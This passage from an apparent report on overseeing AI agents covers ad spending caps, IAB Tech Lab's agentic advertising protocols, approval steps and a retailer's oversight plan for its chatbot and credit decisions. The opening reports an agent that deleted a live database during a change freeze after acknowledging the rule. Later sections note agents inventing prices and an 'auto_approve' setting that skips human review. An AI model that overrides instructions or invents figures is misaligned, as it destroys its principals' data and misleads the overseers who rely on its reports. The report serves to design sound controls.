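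An agent can acknowledge a rule and then break it. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, after acknowledging the instruction not to touch it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that no software enforced the freeze.

#### How limits go wrong

Badly written limits can also block legitimate actions. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into enforceable rules. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could have continued. Reddy and colleagues audited four checks and found that one was right every time it blocked something, while another was right only 5% of the time. Before switching on a new rule, the retailer should therefore run it against last month's conversations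 to see what it would have blocked.

The check also has to happen before the purchase. *Agent Contracts* (2026) explains that a monitor that adds up spending after each action can prevent the next action but not a single oversized one. If the agent books €5,000 of advertising at once, the monitor detects the overspend only after the booking.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the limit. If it can edit the campaign's budget, the budget is only another instruction that it might not follow. The retailer should set the cap from an account the agent can't use. It should also check exactly what the platform caps, since some "daily budgets" are averages, and spending can exceed them on a busy day.

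*Bounded Loops* reports a defect in its own system that could have been found only by asking which test fails if someone deletes the enforcement. The retailer can run a similar check on a test campaign. It sets a €10 cap and has the agent request €50, which the platform should refuse. Then it removes the cap and repeats the request. If the platform still refuses, something other than the cap is blocking the purchase, so the first test did not show that the cap works.

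### The advertising industry's standards for agents

IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for digital advertising, publishes the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). These include working software for agents that buy advertising space and agents that sell it. Version 2.3 came out on 30 July 2026, according to MediaPost's *Tech Lab Updates Agentic Protocols, Releases AAMP 2.3* (2026). Suppose the furniture retailer's agency uses a buyer agent to buy ad space on home-decorating websites.

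#### Prices and their sources

Publishers usually quote a price per thousand ad showings (CPM). Before version 2.3, an agent that lacked a real price could make one up, and an invented CPM of €14 looks just like a real one. PPC Land reports that the new version adds a field recording where each price came from at every step of a negotiation. A company can then trace a price and stop its agent from inventing one.

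The field shows where a price came from but not whether it is reasonable. If a publisher really did ask for €140, the source would be valid, and the agency would need a price ceiling to avoid paying it. In an example from IAB Tech Lab's *Negotiation*, written before the release, the buyer opens at $20 with a ceiling of $30. The seller asks for $32, the buyer offers $22, and the seller comes down to $28. The buyer's software accepts immediately because its rule is to take any price at or below the ceiling. The advertiser can't pay more than $30, but it may have paid $28 for something the seller would have sold for $25.

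Sellers have similar protection. IAB Tech Lab's *Pricing & Access Tiers* describes a floor price and a cap on how much the seller's agent can lower the price in each round. In its example, the formula gives a cut of $3.25, and the cap reduces this to about $1.58. TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Upgrades Open Framework for Agentic Advertising* lists "deterministic negotiation guardrails" (fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement) among the features of version 2.3.

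#### Approving vendors and deals

The vendor approval step limits the buyer agent to publishers the company has approved. According to IAB Tech Lab's *IAB Diligence Platform*, the software removes unapproved sellers from the search results and checks again before it creates a deal. An explicit refusal always blocks the deal. The company can choose whether to block sellers missing from its records, allow them with a warning, or allow them without one.

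The step is off by default. If someone turns on enforcement but forgets to enter the access key, the software skips the check and only logs a warning. If the key is there but the software can't reach the approval service, the purchase stops. The software also stores each answer for 15 minutes by default, so the check before the deal may reuse the answer from the search.

Human approval is also optional, according to IAB Tech Lab's *Ad Buyer Agent*. IAB Tech Lab's *Buyer Guide Overview* explains that the buyer agent waits for a person to approve its recommendations, individually or all at once, before it commits any money. But a setting called "auto_approve", intended for testing, skips this step.

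IAB Tech Lab's *Approval & Human-in-the-Loop* describes a seller's version that pauses the deal for a person's decision and keeps a useful record of that decision, with the person's name and reason. A request that nobody answers within 24 hours expires, so silence doesn't count as consent. If the publisher hasn't enabled approval, however, the agent's recommendation takes effect automatically. Rules that would send only large deals to a person were still being planned in the spring of 2026.

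A name in a record doesn't prove that the person approved anything. PubMatic, which sells advertising technology, requires a one-time passcode for some approvals. PPC Land notes that this would help an agency show a client who had authorised what. The passcode wouldn't show whether the approver had read what they authorised.

The furniture retailer could have all of these protections or almost none, depending on its agency's settings. It should ask the agency to show it a deal being blocked.

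#### How much business uses these standards

Jochen Schlosser of Adform says that very little advertising money passes through AAMP or its rival, the Ad Context Protocol, and that buyers "don't crave for autonomy they crave for assistance" (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). Schlosser isn't a neutral observer, because Adform sells advertising software and pays engineers to support such protocols. IAB Tech Lab announced version 3.0 as a draft in September 2026 and warned companies not to build production systems that depend on it (Rijo, 2026, *IAB Tech Lab gives industry until October 22 to weigh in*).

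### A plan for the furniture retailer

The retailer can now give each decision a level of delegation, a reviewer, a record and a trigger for stopping. It should set the triggers in advance, because a manager in the middle of a profitable campaign will find reasons to delay stopping.

| Decision | Who or what decides | Reviewer | Record | Trigger for stopping | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
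| Bids and delivery of sofa advertisements | Software, up to €1,200 a day | Marketing manager | Daily spending and changes to settings | Cost per sale at twice the target for three days | 4 |
| Advertising pictures and wording | Software drafts, a person approves | Marketing assistant | Approved versions and versions shown | A live version that nobody approved | 4 |
| Delivery of credit advertisements | Software, within a fixed budget | Compliance officer | Audience by age and gender, and how often people see each advertisement | Signs that it is repeatedly reaching people in financial difficulty | 3 |
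| Discounts | Software, up to 10% each and €10,000 a month | Sales manager | Each offer and the data behind it | Half the monthly total gone in a week | 4 |
| Chatbot replies | Software for stock, delivery and returns; staff for credit, safety and complaints | Customer service manager | Whole conversation and current policies | One false statement about safety or credit, or two about returns | 50 |
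| Credit applications | A person, with a score from software | Trained credit staff | The reviewer's first view, final decision and reasons | Late payments above 5%, or a gap between groups that chance can't explain | 50 |
| Requests to reconsider a refusal | A different person | Head of finance | New information and the result | Several reversals for the same reason | 5 |
| Group audits and overall supervision | A person | Named owner | Quarterly report | Not applicable | 6 |

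The total is 126 hours a month, a little less than one full-time job. The chatbot figure includes 10 hours to read 150 conversations at four minutes each, and 40 hours for the 5% of conversations that go to staff, at eight minutes each. Credit applications take ten minutes each. About three-quarters of the total goes to people who have asked for credit or have a problem that the chatbot isn't allowed to handle. Advertising takes 11 hours, mostly because staff rely on the caps at night and at weekends.

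The staff who decide on credit should report to finance, so that their pay doesn't depend on sales. They should also write down their own view before they see the score. After a year, the retailer can compare their decisions with what borrowers repaid to find out whether the staff are improving on the score.

Making customers wait also costs money. If one applicant in twenty gives up before the next morning, the retailer loses 15 sales a month. At €300 profit each, that is €4,500, compared with €1,500 for 50 hours of review at €30 an hour. But with about 14 applications per working day, the retailer would struggle to show that automation is necessary for the contract, even if it would be more profitable. A better option is to offer an instant automated answer to customers who explicitly consent to one, and a person's answer the next morning to everyone else. Customers who choose the instant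 answer would keep the usual safeguards.

The discount row is the easiest to get wrong, because an individual discount looks harmless. EU law requires a notice for personalised prices. The retailer can build that notice into the page, and nobody has to approve each discount.

### The case against approving every output

Jamie Domenici, marketing chief of the marketing software company Klaviyo, argues in AdNews' *Why human-in-the-loop is the wrong way to think about AI marketing* (2026) that having people approve AI's work is a poor use of their time. Domenici says AI can now run a whole campaign from one prompt, including the audience, wording and timing, and produces more than any team could check line by line. Domenici compares the marketer to a conductor, who knows how the piece should sound without playing every instrument, and argues that people should set the strategy, protect the brand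 and understand the customer.

Klaviyo benefits if customers automate more, but the argument is right about most of the furniture retailer's output. At five replies per chat conversation and thirty seconds to approve each, staff would need 250 hours a month for the chatbot alone, twice the time in the whole plan. Customers would also have to wait for every answer.

An hour spent on the chatbot's goal would do more good than an hour spent approving individual replies. If the retailer judges the chatbot by sales, the chatbot will favour whatever closes a sale, including optimistic delivery dates. If the retailer counts only sales that customers don't later cancel or return, false promises are less likely to improve the chatbot's results. Someone approving replies one at a time probably wouldn't notice that the goal was the problem.

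Some agency executives take the opposite view. Brinsa reports that Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media wants humans in the loop for every task. An agency that sells its staff's work has an interest in saying so. Keeping humans in the loop can't mean that a person approves every bid.

Unlike a conductor, who hears every wrong note as the orchestra plays it, the marketing manager hears none of the 6,000 conversations unless someone samples them. She also can't tell from the sales figures which customers the software passed over. Domenici wants marketers to notice when something works technically but feels wrong, and they can do that only by looking at some of the output. So setting goals and limits can replace approval of each item, but not the sampling and audits.

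The law also gives individuals rights that managers can't satisfy just by choosing good goals. Software can handle some of these rights without human judgement, for example by removing a customer from the list as soon as she objects to direct marketing. But if the retailer automates a credit refusal, the customer can ask for a person to intervene. From December 2027, the AI Act's oversight duties will also apply to the credit-scoring system.

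Suppose software refuses a customer credit for a bed because her file contains someone else's debts. Even if the retailer is meeting its target of keeping late payments under 5% and approves men and women at the same rate, she needs a person who can look at the file, correct it and change the result.
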